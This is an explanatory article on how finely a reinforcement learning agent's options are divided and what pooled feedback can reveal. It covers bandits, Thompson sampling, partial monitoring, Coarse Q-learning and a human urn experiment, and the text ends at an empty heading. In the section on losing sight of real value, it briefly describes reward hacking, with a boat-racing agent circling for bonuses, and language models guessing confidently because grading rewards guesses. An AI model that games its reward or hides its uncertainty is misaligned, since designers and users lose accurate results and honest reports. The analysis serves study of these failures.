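# How finely an agent's options are divided, and what its feedback can tell apart

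## What feedback reveals about options that are grouped together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by making choices and receiving a reward, a number that scores each result. The agent can compare only the options its designer gives it. A news website might treat each article or each topic as an option. A medical trial might compare individual drugs or whole classes of drug. The granularity of the options, meaning how finely the designer divides the possibilities, limits what the agent can learn. When one option covers several different things, the rewards reflect the group as a whole, so the agent may never learn that the group contains a very good member and a very bad one.

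Reward is also distinct from real value, which is what the designer wants more of. Reward may measure real value well or badly. Grouping options causes problems even when the two match perfectly, so it is easiest to begin with that case.

### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the agent K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that option's fixed probability distribution. The agent doesn't see what rewards the other options would have given. On a news site, the options might be headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

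An option's mean reward is the average of its reward distribution. The agent does not know this number, so it keeps a value estimate, typically the average of the rewards that option has given so far. It has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing what already looks best). Its policy is its rule for choosing options. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees some information about the situation, such as the reader's location, and the policy maps that information to an option.

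The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice:

R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the highest mean reward among the options, μ(a₁) is the mean reward of the option chosen in round 1, and so on. Low regret means the agent soon settled on the best option in the list. It does not guarantee that the agent chose well among alternatives that the list groups into a single option.

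Thompson sampling, a widely used way to keep regret low, dates from 1933 and was meant for clinical trials. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain it for rewards of 0 or 1 in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. The agent represents its belief about each option's probability of success as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Each belief starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally plausible. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The mean of the belief is α/(α + β), and the belief narrows as α and β grow. In each round, the agent draws one random value from each option's belief and chooses the option with the highest draw.

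Suppose an agent has tried two options 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy agent, which always takes the option with the highest estimate, would stay with the first and probably never try the third again. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 respectively. The agent therefore keeps trying the third option, where more results might change which option it prefers. This reduces its uncertainty about the options, but not about what is grouped inside each one.

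### The value of a category is a weighted average

Many options are categories, groups of different items that the agent chooses and evaluates as one. Jehiel and Satpathy (2024), in *Learning to Choose with Categories*, describe a newcomer to Paris who learns about wine by region, such as Bordeaux or Chianti, rather than by bottle. She keeps one estimate per category and, after each bottle, moves that category's estimate toward the reward she just received. The step shrinks as her experience grows, so the estimate is in effect the plain average of the rewards from every bottle she has drunk in that category.

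What does that average converge to? Write m₁ for the mean reward of the first item in category C, and w₁ for the share of the category's uses in which that item is the one used. The shares add up to 1. If they hold steady, the pooled estimate approaches

V(C) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Jehiel and Satpathy focus mainly on the harder case, where the agent's own choices shift the shares. They also point out two cases in which the shares cannot matter. If each category has only one item, the agent learns every item's true mean, and if all the items in a category have the same mean, any mixture of them has that mean too.

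The same identity underlies reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) states that the value of a situation under a policy is the sum of the values of the available actions, each multiplied by the probability that the policy takes it. A situation's value therefore depends on how the agent acts in it, just as a category's value depends on how its members are picked.

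Two categories can have the same average value even when the items in one of them have very different values. For example, category A might hold two items with values 0.9 and 0.1, while category B holds two items with a value of 0.5 each. Every reward is 1 or 0, and an item's value is the probability that its reward is 1. When the agent chooses a category, a coin toss picks the item, and the agent does not see which item it got. Then V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and V(B) = 0.5 as well.

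A single reward from either A or B is 1 with probability one half, so the two streams of rewards are statistically identical, and no amount of this data will show that the 0.9 item is available. A Thompson sampling agent that has chosen A 1,000 times and seen 500 successes holds the belief Beta(501, 501). Its standard deviation is about 0.016, which puts 0.9 about 25 standard deviations from the mean. The agent is right to be so confident, because the average of A is 0.5. Its regret, counted over the two categories, is zero whatever it does. Yet an agent that could choose the 0.9 item directly would expect about 400 more in total reward over the same 1,000 rounds.

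The tie also depends on the coin toss. With the same items, A would measure 0.66 and beat B if its better item were picked 70% of the time. If that item were picked 30% of the time, A would measure 0.34 and lose.

Rewards can expose the hidden item if the observer knows which of them came from the same item. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) studied data from a mixture of m hidden sources, collected in groups whose members all share one source. They proved that groups of 2m − 1 observations are enough to identify any such mixture, and that for every m some mixtures remain ambiguous with groups of 2m − 2. For two hidden items, groups of three rewards are therefore enough, provided the observer knows that the rewards in each group came from the same item.

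The example shows why two rewards from the same item may not be enough. Both are 1 with probability 0.41 in A, against 0.25 in B, so pairs do reveal that A is uneven. But a category with items worth 1 and 0.18, used about 39% and 61% of the time, would produce the same pairs with the same probabilities. Telling it apart from A takes a third reward from the same item. Rewards with more possible values can also help. If A's items paid exactly 0.9 and 0.1 every time, the raw record would show two clusters, though a pooled estimate would lose that information. Even an agent that had worked all this out would know only that a better item exists, and would need an option that selects that item to benefit from it.

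### What it is worth to split an option

Good (1967) proved that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a companion result about the benefit of dividing up one's own options. Their agent considers a coarse act that it currently rates best or tied for best. The act could happen in two ways, worth u₁ and u₂, and if the agent performs the act without choosing between them, the first happens with probability q. The agent does not yet know these numbers, but its current rating of the act equals the expected value E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

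If the agent splits the act and learns what the parts are worth, it can take the better one. A weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger of them, so

E[max(u₁, u₂)] ≥ E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Choosing after learning what each part is worth is at least as good, on average, as choosing the bundle. It is also at least as good as picking one part blind, because the expected value of the best part is never below the highest expected value of any single part. Suppose the agent knows that A contains one item worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1, but not which is which. Each item then has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent can expect no more than 0.5. Once it learns which is which, it can choose the item worth 0.9. Giving the items separate labels without learning their values would leave its expected value at 0.5.

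The gain is zero if the parts are certain to be equal, as in B. London and Mohseni show that any chance of a difference makes the gain strictly positive, provided that the bundle is currently the best act and both parts had some chance of coming about under it. A category that already delivers its best member every time therefore gains nothing from a split. Splitting an inferior category with items worth 0.4 and 0.2 also gains nothing while B offers 0.5, because neither part would change the agent's choice.

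London and Mohseni have in mind agents who are unsure of their own values, but the inequality is arithmetic and applies equally to uncertain rewards. The larger difference from a working bandit is that the theorem assumes splitting is free and reveals the values at once. A bandit learner has to estimate the values round by round, spending some rounds on the 0.1 item, and it needs separate evidence for every added option. London and Mohseni also extend the result to a fixed cost per split. If the expected gain shrinks with each split, the agent should keep splitting as long as the next gain covers that cost. An argument for coarse options therefore has to rest on the extra learning that finer options require, or on a fault in the reward.

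### Three ways to lose sight of real value

Learning is value-blind when the agent's estimates or choices do not respond to differences in real value between the things it chooses. One cause is grouping unlike things into a single option, a problem also known outside computing. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on causal inference, describes a hypothetical study that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week to lose weight. Unknown to the researcher, some of the rides are hilly and others flat. "Bicycle riding" is then two treatments under one name, and the same person could respond differently to each. Treating hilly and flat rides as separate options fixes the problem.

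Splitting options doesn't help when the reward gives different results the same score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) find this fault in the way developers commonly grade language models. A correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. Guessing and admitting ignorance are separate options, but a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise similar model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confident falsehoods survive training, and they propose changing the scoring.

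A reward can also measure the wrong thing, so that a worse result scores higher than a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. With a reward like that, dividing options more finely can make results worse. Suppose the item in A that earns 0.9 is really worth 0.1 to the designer, and the item that earns 0.1 is worth 0.9. While the agent can choose only A as a whole, real value averages 0.5. Once A is split, the agent learns to pick the item with the higher reward, and real value falls to 0.1. The theorem on splitting still holds, because its guarantee applies to reward and not to real value.

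Skalse and colleagues give definitions that distinguish a coarse reward from a wrong one. A reward is a simplification of real value if it turns some differences into ties and never reverses an order. The reward and real value are a "hackable" pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. A reward meant as a simplification can easily turn out to be hackable. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a reward of 1 for each. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the reward never reverses an order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward favors cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points against 1), even though cleaning the kitchen alone is worth more (3 against 2.5).

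Mixed options make such reversals much more common. Skalse and colleagues show this with a bell-shaped real value and a step-shaped reward, but a simpler example needs only three results. Suppose their real values are 0, 0.4 and 1, and a pass mark turns these into rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The reward puts no two of these results in the wrong order. But an option that gives the worst or the best result on a coin toss has a higher real value than one that always gives the middle result (0.5 against 0.4), and a lower reward (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may randomize its choices freely, such reversals are unavoidable unless the reward and the real value rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

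If the agent could choose the three results separately, the reversal would shrink to a tie between the best result and the middling one. But the agent cannot split some mixtures, because it does not know enough to separate their parts. A guess is one example, since a model that could tell its right guesses from its wrong ones would not need to guess. If the designer counts a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and "I don't know" as 0, a guess that is right one time in five is worth −0.6 on average, yet the feedback scores it 0.2.

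## Checking whether feedback can rank the categories correctly

A reward with wrong scores can still contain the information an agent needs. In the guessing example, each score shows whether the guess was right, so anyone who knows what right and wrong answers are really worth can convert the average score of 0.2 into the true average value of −0.6 and see that "I don't know" is the better option. The model goes wrong because it treats the score as the value. In other cases, the feedback looks the same whichever option is better, so no learning method can tell which one is. A designer can check for this problem before the agent makes any choices.

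### Whether the signals could rank the options at all

Partial monitoring is the part of learning theory that separates an agent's losses from what it observes. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes games with two tables. The loss table gives the loss for every option under every possible outcome, and the feedback table gives the corresponding signal. In each round, the agent picks an option while the environment determines the outcome. The agent then sees the signal but not the loss. It knows both tables in advance, so it is uncertain only about the outcomes. A bandit is the special case in which the signal is the loss itself. To study real value, one can define the loss as the shortfall in real value and the signal as the reward.

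One of their examples has two options and six outcomes. Across outcomes 1 to 6, option 1 has losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and option 2 has losses of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The signals identify outcomes 1 to 4, but outcomes 5 and 6 look the same whichever option the agent picks. In two possible worlds, X and Y, outcome 1 occurs in 45% of rounds. The remaining rounds bring outcome 5 in X and outcome 6 in Y. Option 1 is better in X, with an average loss of 3.2 against 3.8 for option 2, but option 2 is better in Y, with 3.25 against 3.75.

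The agent sees the same signals with the same frequencies in both worlds, so on average it behaves the same way in both. If it picks option 1 in a share p of the rounds, its regret per round is 0.5p in Y and 0.6(1 − p) in X. The larger of these is smallest at p = 6/11, where regret is about 0.27 per round in both worlds, however much data the agent collects.

Bartók and colleagues give a test that needs only the two tables. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of options i and k, someone could attach a number to each signal of each option so that, under every outcome,

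loss of i − loss of k = f₁(signal from option 1) + f₂(signal from option 2) + … + f_N(signal from option N)

The agent can then estimate the difference in loss between i and k by trying all the options, averaging the numbers for each one and adding up the averages. This is impossible in the example because outcomes 5 and 6 give the same signals, so the right-hand side has to be the same for both. But the losses of i and k differ by 3 under outcome 5 and by 5 under outcome 6.

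Local observability is a stricter condition because it limits which options the agent can use to get information. Two options are neighbors if the outcome frequencies that make one best border directly on those that make the other best. A game is locally observable if the agent can compare every pair of neighbors using only signals from those two options and from any others that are equally good whenever the two tie for best. The agent then doesn't have to pick a clearly worse option just to make the comparison.

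These conditions sort the games into four classes. What separates the classes is how fast the worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T, when the agent uses the best possible learning method:

- Trivial games have one option that is best whatever happens, and the regret is zero.
- Easy games are locally observable, and regret grows like √T.
- Hard games are globally but not locally observable, and regret grows like T^(2/3).
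- Hopeless games are not globally observable, and regret grows like T.

Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds would be about 1,000 in an easy game, 10,000 in a hard one and 1,000,000 in a hopeless one. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) attributes the difference between easy and hard games to the regret incurred in getting information, which is small in easy games and large in hard ones.

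Every bandit is locally observable, but selling at a posted price is harder. Each buyer has a secret maximum price, and the seller learns only whether the buyer accepted. The seller can compare two adjacent prices using only the sales records at those prices. To compare prices 1 and 3, however, the seller needs to know how many buyers would pay 1 but not 2, and can find out only by charging 2. When 2 is a worse price than either, each such test costs money, which puts pricing in the hard class.

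The classification still holds, and later papers have extended it to more games. Bartók and colleagues proved it for outcomes that occur at random. When an adversary chooses the outcomes, they had to exclude games with duplicate options or with options that are best only where another option is also best. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) removed that restriction. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extended the four classes to games whose losses and signals depend linearly on unknown quantities, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) uses the same conditions for the adversarial version of those games.

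An agent that sees the reward of whatever it chose will usually pass the test, at least when reward and real value agree. But passing means only that some learning method could rank the options correctly. The method in use may discard information needed for the ranking, for example by keeping only one pooled estimate per category.

### One estimate per category when the menu changes

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it toward each new result. In *Coarse Q-learning*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2026) study what happens when the agent keeps an estimate for each category of actions instead. Their agent is again the newcomer to Paris, but each restaurant has a different wine list, and few stock wines from every region. A round goes as follows.

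1. Chance picks a menu from a fixed set, with fixed probabilities.
2. The agent looks up its estimate for each category on the menu. It has one number per category, and the number is the same whatever else is on the menu.
3. It picks category s with probability exp(βvₛ) divided by the sum of exp(βv) over all the available categories, where v is the estimate. This is the softmax rule, and β measures how sensitive the agent is to differences. At β = 0 it picks at random. With two categories and β = 10, a lead of 0.1 gives the better-rated category a 73% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 99.3%.
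4. If the menu offers several items from the chosen category, the agent takes one of them at random.
5. It receives a reward r and updates only the chosen category, from vₛ to vₛ + α(r − vₛ). As before, the step size α shrinks with use.

Jehiel and Satpathy also allow for an agent that cares about future rounds. Its choices don't affect later menus, so in the long run, counting future rounds adds the same amount to every category's estimate and doesn't change how the categories compare.

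Where do the estimates settle, if they settle? Write p(ω) for the probability of menu ω, σₛ(ω, v) for the probability that the agent picks category s from that menu given its current estimates, and πₛ(ω) for the average reward of s on that menu. The estimates are at rest when, for every category,

vₛ = Σ p(ω) σₛ(ω, v) πₛ(ω) / Σ p(ω) σₛ(ω, v)

with both sums running over the menus that include s. The right-hand side is a weighted average, as it is for any pooled estimate, but here the weights depend on the estimates themselves. When vₛ rises, the agent picks s more often on the menus where s has competition. That changes the mix of rewards that s brings in, which changes vₛ again. A solution is a set of estimates that reproduces itself. There is always at least one, though there may be several, and the agent may never reach any of them.

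### Self-confirming rankings and permanent ties

The simplest examples have two categories, L and R, and three equally likely menus. On one menu, the agent chooses between an L item worth 2 and an R item worth 1. On the other two it has no choice, because one offers only an L item and the other only an R item. The examples differ only in the payoffs of these two forced items.

Let x be the probability that the agent picks L when it has the choice. If the forced payoffs are z_L and z_R, the equation becomes

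v_L = (2x + z_L) / (x + 1) and v_R = (1 − x + z_R) / (2 − x)

The table gives the resulting estimates for three ways of choosing.

| Forced payoffs | Always picks L (x = 1) | Always picks R (x = 0) | Even coin toss (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L −0.25, R 0.25 | L 0.875, R 0.250 | L −0.250, R 0.625 | L 0.5, R 0.5 |
| L 2.75, R 3.25 | L 2.375, R 3.250 | L 2.750, R 2.125 | L 2.5, R 2.5 |

With the low forced payoffs, both rankings are self-confirming. An agent that prefers L keeps receiving the payoff of 2, which raises L's average, while its estimate of R comes only from forced rounds. An agent that prefers R keeps receiving 1, and its estimate of L comes from the forced payoff of −0.25. Each agent's estimates correctly describe its own experience and support its preference, but the agent that prefers L earns an average of 2/3 per round and the one that prefers R earns 1/3. Early luck or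 the starting estimates can determine which preference an agent develops. The coin toss also solves the equation, but it is unstable at β = 10, where any small lead for either category grows until the agent settles on that category.

Ordinary exploration doesn't correct a preference for R. If the agent deliberately picks L in 10% of the rounds where it has the choice, it will get 2 from L thousands of times over a long run. Its estimate of L will still reach only about −0.05, against 0.61 for R, because the forced rounds outnumber the good ones ten to one. By the formulas, L's estimate stays below R's for every x below one half. Lowering the sensitivity doesn't help either, because below β = 3 the coin toss becomes stable, and a more random agent can end up indifferent between an item worth 2 and an item worth 1.

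The feedback here is good enough to rank the categories correctly. The agent sees which categories are available, so it could keep separate averages for the rounds with a real choice and would soon find that L averages 2 and R averages 1. It loses this information when it combines those rewards with the ones from forced rounds.

The high forced payoffs have the opposite effect. If the agent always picked L, L's average would fall to 2.375 while R's stayed at 3.25, so R would look better. If it always picked R, R's average would fall to 2.125 and L would look better at 2.75. Whichever category is ahead gets more of its evidence from the competitive menu, where rewards are lower, so its average falls. Both estimates settle at 2.5, and the agent chooses between rewards of 2 and 1 with equal probability indefinitely. It earns 2.5 per round, whereas always taking L would earn about 2.67.

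Jehiel and Satpathy prove that these patterns hold generally, provided that each category sometimes appears alone and the larger menus link all the categories together. If all the forced payoffs are high enough, the agent reaches a single resting point from any start, and at high sensitivity at least two categories tie there. If they are all low enough, at least one strict ranking sustains itself. Under further conditions on the menus, every strict ranking does, so five categories would have 120 self-sustaining rankings.

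They also sketch how a retailer might use this. An online platform earns more on its own brand, which is somewhat worse than rival brands when shoppers see them side by side. The platform could show its most attractive own-brand products without competitors and its ordinary ones alongside rivals. Shoppers who judge by category would credit the brand for the good experiences. Jehiel and Satpathy expect these shoppers to move toward indifference between the brand and its rivals, and to buy more of the brand.

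Replacing the crude update rule with a more careful one doesn't prevent these problems when a category's contents change with the menu. Jehiel and Satpathy show that, for an agent that ignores the future, the pooled estimate with suitable step sizes is exactly the average belief of a Bayesian who assumes that every reward in a category comes from one fixed distribution. For rewards of 0 or 1, this includes the Beta beliefs used in Thompson sampling.

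### A ranking that never settles

With three categories, every resting point may be unstable, and then the estimates never settle. Jehiel and Satpathy base their example on rock, paper, scissors. The simplest version has six equally likely menus. Three offer a pair of categories, where the winner under the usual rules yields 1 and the loser yields −1. The other three offer a single category, which the agent must choose, for a payoff between −1 and 0, say −0.5.

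Suppose the agent is highly sensitive and ranks rock first, paper second and scissors third. It picks rock from both pairs that include rock, winning one and losing one, so rock averages (1 − 1 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.17. It picks scissors only when scissors is the only option, so scissors averages −0.5. It picks paper when paper is the only option and when the other option is scissors. Paper loses to scissors, so paper averages (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75, which is below scissors.

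That puts scissors in the middle. The agent now picks scissors over paper. Scissors wins, so its estimate moves toward (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and it overtakes rock for first place. Rock, now in the middle, faces paper, loses, and falls to last. These two moves keep alternating. After six changes, the ranking has passed through every possible order of the three and returned to where it began.

The middle-ranked category always performs either best or worst, so no ranking is self-confirming. The only resting point has all three categories tied, and for a sensitive agent it is unstable. The cycle survives small changes to the payoffs or to the menu probabilities, but it depends on the forced payoffs. If these are 0 or above, the tie becomes stable and the agent settles there. If they are −1 or below, several strict rankings become self-confirming.

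No ranking would have served this agent well anyway. Picking the winner of every pair means choosing rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, and no list with one number per category can represent those choices. An agent that always picked the winner would earn 0.25 per round on average, while an agent that followed any fixed ranking would earn less than zero.

The cycle would be hard to recognize in a log. Each update has less weight than the one before, so each pass through the cycle takes many more rounds than the last. Jehiel and Satpathy note that over a finite period the cycle may look like noise or slow convergence. An observer waiting for the estimates to settle could easily conclude, wrongly, that they have.

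### Four conditions that make pooling harmless

These problems all come from a loop in which the estimates affect the choices and the choices affect the evidence behind the estimates. Jehiel and Satpathy list four conditions that break the loop. Any one of them makes every category's estimate converge to a fixed number, whatever the starting point. A designer can use the conditions as a checklist, as long as the designer also knows what each one leaves unresolved.

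1. *Does the agent choose without regard to its estimates?* If it picks among the available categories at random, the estimates cannot influence their own evidence. This condition may hold during a test phase, but it doesn't make the estimates good guides to action. In both examples with L and R, random choice produces an exact tie, although L is worth twice as much as R in the only round where the agent has a choice.

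2. *Does every item have its own estimate?* Each estimate then converges to that item's mean reward, provided the agent goes on trying every item. The condition doesn't say how long this takes, and it gives no assurance about items that the agent has stopped trying.

3. *Is every category available in every round?* The competition is then always the same, so a category's popularity cannot change the mix of menus behind its estimate. The estimate converges to the average of the items on offer, which can still hide a very good one. The items standing for a category may also change from round to round. Suppose a category offers an item worth 0.9 in half the rounds and one worth 0.1 in the other half, next to a rival that always pays 0.45. The agent will settle on the uneven category and earn 0.5, when picking the better one each time would earn 0.675.

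4. *Do all the items in each category have the same mean reward?* This is the only condition under which pooling hides nothing about average reward. It still says nothing about real value, since items with equal rewards may be worth very different amounts to the designer. It also has to remain true as new items join the category.

The fourth condition has a weaker version. If every item in one category has a higher mean than every item in another, no mixture of items can reverse the order of the categories. For example, if the items in one category have means of 0.9 and 0.6 and those in the other have means of 0.5 and 0.1, the agent will rank the categories correctly. But it will still take the 0.6 item about half the time if both items in the better category are always available.

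A system that meets none of the conditions may still work. The designer can test it directly if the log records the menu along with each reward, and if each category is sometimes the only one available. For each possible ranking, the designer assumes that the agent always picks the highest-ranked category on the menu, calculates the average reward each category would then receive, and checks whether those averages reproduce the ranking. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that, for a sufficiently sensitive agent, a strict ranking that passes this test is stable against small disturbances, and that learning has some chance of ending there. If more than one ranking passes, the outcome can depend on the starting point. If none passes, the designer should expect ties or cycling. With two categories there are only two rankings to check, but with ten there are over 3.6 million.

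A ranking can pass and still be wrong, like the preference for R in the example with low forced payoffs. So it is also worth comparing the ranking with the menu-by-menu averages.

### Valuation equilibrium and an experiment with people

The idea of a ranking that confirms itself predates the learning model. Jehiel and Samet (2007) introduced it in *Valuation equilibrium* for games in which players move in turn. Each player sorts the available moves into similarity classes and gives each class a single value. In a valuation equilibrium, the player chooses a move from the class with the highest value at every point, and each class's value equals the average payoff the player actually gets when play passes through that class. The resting points of Coarse Q-learning are smoothed versions of these equilibria, with softmax in place of a strict preference for the highest value. As the sensitivity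 grows, the resting points approach valuation equilibria, though some valuation equilibria are never approached this way.

*Multi-state choices with aggregate feedback on unfamiliar alternatives* (Jehiel and Singh, 2021) tested whether people learn like this, using 235 participants, mostly students, in Paris. Each session had 18 to 20 participants and lasted 70 rounds. In every round, half the participants were in state 1 and chose between a blue urn and a red one, while the other half were in state 2 and chose between a green urn and a red one. The computer drew a ball from the chosen urn, and black balls could earn money. The blue urn held 30% black balls and the green urn 70%, and everyone saw the results of 100 practice draws from each. All that participants knew about the red urns at the start was that their contents might differ between the two states.

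After each round, the participants saw how many people had chosen each color and how many black balls each color had produced, but not their own result. The feedback combined the two red urns, so a participant who wanted to judge red in state 2 had only the combined figure. Jehiel and Singh ran three treatments with different red urns, whose contents they chose so that a person who pools the red urns would end up choosing differently from one who knows what is in each.

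| Treatment | Share of black balls in red (state 1, state 2) | Best choices (state 1, state 2) | Valuation equilibrium (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.8 | red, red | red, green |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.6 | red, green | red, red |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.9 | blue, red | blue, green |

Treatment 1 shows how the predictions arise. Even if everyone picked red in both states, its pooled value would be only 0.6, which is less than green's 0.7, so people in state 2 move to green. The pooled value then reflects only the state 1 urn and falls to 0.4. This makes red look even worse to people in state 2, although it is worth 0.8 there.

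In the final rounds, the most common choices matched the valuation equilibrium in every treatment. In state 1 the equilibrium is also the best choice, so only state 2 can show which of the two people followed. In state 2, most people avoided red in treatments 1 and 3, where it was the better urn, and chose it in treatment 2, where it was the worse one. The match was still far from perfect, since about 40% of people in state 1 of treatment 3 picked red, which had only a 10% chance of a black ball.

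Jehiel and Singh also ran control sessions with separate feedback for the two red urns, and choices in those sessions moved toward the best ones. This is good evidence that the pooled feedback caused the mistakes. The change was incomplete, however, as only 49% of the choices in state 2 were red by the end of the control sessions that used the urns of treatment 1.

The payoffs are less clear. With the urns from treatment 3, participants averaged 37.7 black balls over the 70 rounds with separate feedback and 32.5 with pooled feedback. Perfect play would have averaged 42, and play exactly at the valuation equilibrium would have averaged 35. With the urns from treatment 1, the pooled group did slightly better, at 38.7 against 38.2, although Jehiel and Singh describe payoffs as higher with separate feedback. Participants had less to lose there, because equilibrium play would average only 3.5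 fewer balls than perfect play. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the control sessions used the urns from treatments 1 and 2 or 1 and 3, so the payoff comparison needs some caution.

The pooled feedback in this experiment was not hopeless in the partial monitoring sense, because a careful participant could have used rounds with different mixtures to work out what each red urn was worth. With ten people in each state, seven choices of blue meant three choices of red in state 1, and the number of green choices gave the same information for state 2. Jehiel and Singh compared a model of such a participant, who updates beliefs about both red urns by Bayes' rule, with a model that keeps one running value for red. The pooled model fitted the choices better overall and described 83% of the participants better. This comparison depends on the particular Bayesian model used. Its best-fitting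 version assumed that each red urn held between three and seven black balls out of ten, which rules out the true contents of at least one red urn in every treatment. However, versions with wider starting beliefs fitted the choices less well.

Jehiel and Singh also looked for signs that people value an option less because its feedback is ambiguous, and found essentially none. Participants knew that the two red urns could differ but used the combined number as if the urns were the same. The experiment provides no evidence about cycles or multiple self-confirming rankings, because every treatment had a single predicted outcome.

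### What the model leaves out

The categories in Coarse Q-learning never change. A real agent, or its designer, might split a category whose rewards vary suspiciously or merge two that look alike. Jehiel and Samet tentatively suggested letting players group moves by whether each move does better or worse than the payoff the player has come to expect. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, a survey of models in which people form expectations about whole groups of situations, Jehiel (2026) names the open question of how those groups form as a next step for research.

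Choice within a category is also random. The proofs cover any other fixed rule, such as taking the first item on the list, but not one that improves with experience. An agent that learned which Bordeaux to order would raise the average for Bordeaux over time, so methods that learn within categories need a separate analysis.

Menus appear at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the agent's past actions. This assumption is reasonable for someone who visits restaurants at random, but less so when today's choice affects tomorrow's options or when a platform selects what to show.

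The results describe the long run, after random ups and downs have averaged out, and most of them apply to an agent that is highly sensitive to differences. The main equations also assume step sizes that let the agent learn about rarely chosen categories as fast as about popular ones. Jehiel and Satpathy report that their results still hold with ordinary step sizes, except for their proof that learning with two categories settles from any starting point. They have only partly explored the middle range of forced payoffs, where they know that cycling can occur but not everything else that might.

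Keeping a separate estimate for every item on every menu would fix the problem in all the examples above, but the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of items. The example with L and R would need only four estimates instead of two. With n items and every possible menu, the agent needs n × 2^(n−1) estimates, which is 5,120 for ten items and more than ten million for twenty. The agent would hardly ever update most of them.

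## Deciding how finely to divide the options

Giving every item its own estimate removes the errors from pooling, but each estimate then needs its own evidence. A designer needs far fewer estimates when similar options have similar values. For example, a slightly larger dose of a drug usually has a slightly different effect, so a few well-spaced doses can represent the whole range. The designer then has to decide how many doses to use.

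### The trade-off on a line

Suppose the options are the points between 0 and 1, such as doses from nothing to the maximum, and the mean reward μ changes by at most L per unit:

|μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

This is called a Lipschitz condition. With L = 1, the mean rewards of two doses 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1. Slivkins analyzes the simplest approach, which is to cut the line into K equal intervals, choose one option to represent each interval, and run an ordinary bandit method on those K options. The regret then has two sources.

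One loss comes from learning which option is best. Over T rounds, the agent can try each of its K options about T/K times, enough to estimate each mean reward to within about √(K ln T / T). If it can't distinguish options whose means differ by less than that, it may lose about that much per round, or √(K T ln T) in total. Thompson sampling and other standard methods achieve this rate.

The other is the cost of the gaps between options. The best dose lies in one of the intervals, and everything in that interval is within 1/K of it. Whatever point or mixture of points the option delivers, its mean reward is at most L/K below the best, so the gaps cost at most TL/K over the whole run. Leaving out constant factors,

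regret ≈ √(K T ln T) + T L / K

More options raise the learning cost and lower the gap cost. Setting the two equal gives K³ = L²T / ln T, or

K = (L² T / ln T)^(1/3)

With L = 1, that is about 10 options for 10,000 rounds and 42 for a million. If the mean reward can change eight times as fast, the agent needs four times as many options. The table shows the two losses for 10,000 rounds and L = 1.

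| Options | Learning cost | Gap cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 429 | 5,000 | 5,429 |
| 5 | 679 | 2,000 | 2,679 |
| 10 | 960 | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| 16 | 1,214 | 625 | 1,839 |
| 50 | 2,146 | 200 | 2,346 |
| 100 | 3,035 | 100 | 3,135 |
| 1,000 | 9,597 | 10 | 9,607 |

The total is lowest at 16 options rather than 10, because making the two terms equal doesn't quite minimize their sum, but the total at 10 is only about 6% higher. Anything from 8 to 40 options stays within 20% of the minimum, so rough estimates of L and T are enough. An agent that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can guess. Each time it reaches the guessed number, it doubles the guess and restarts with a finer grid.

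At the balanced K, regret is of order L^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Regret per round then falls like T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

No learning method can guarantee regret of lower order than T^(2/3) over T rounds in the worst case. Slivkins's proof uses a mean reward that is 1/2 everywhere except for one small bump. With a million rounds, 100 intervals and a maximum slope of 1, a bump that fits inside one interval can rise only 0.005 above the rest. Telling a success rate of 0.505 from one of 0.5 takes on the order of 1/0.005² = 40,000 trials, so searching all 100 intervals would take about four million. The agent runs out of rounds first and loses about 0.005 per round, or 5,000 in total, which is the same order as T^(2/3) = 10,000.

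### More dimensions

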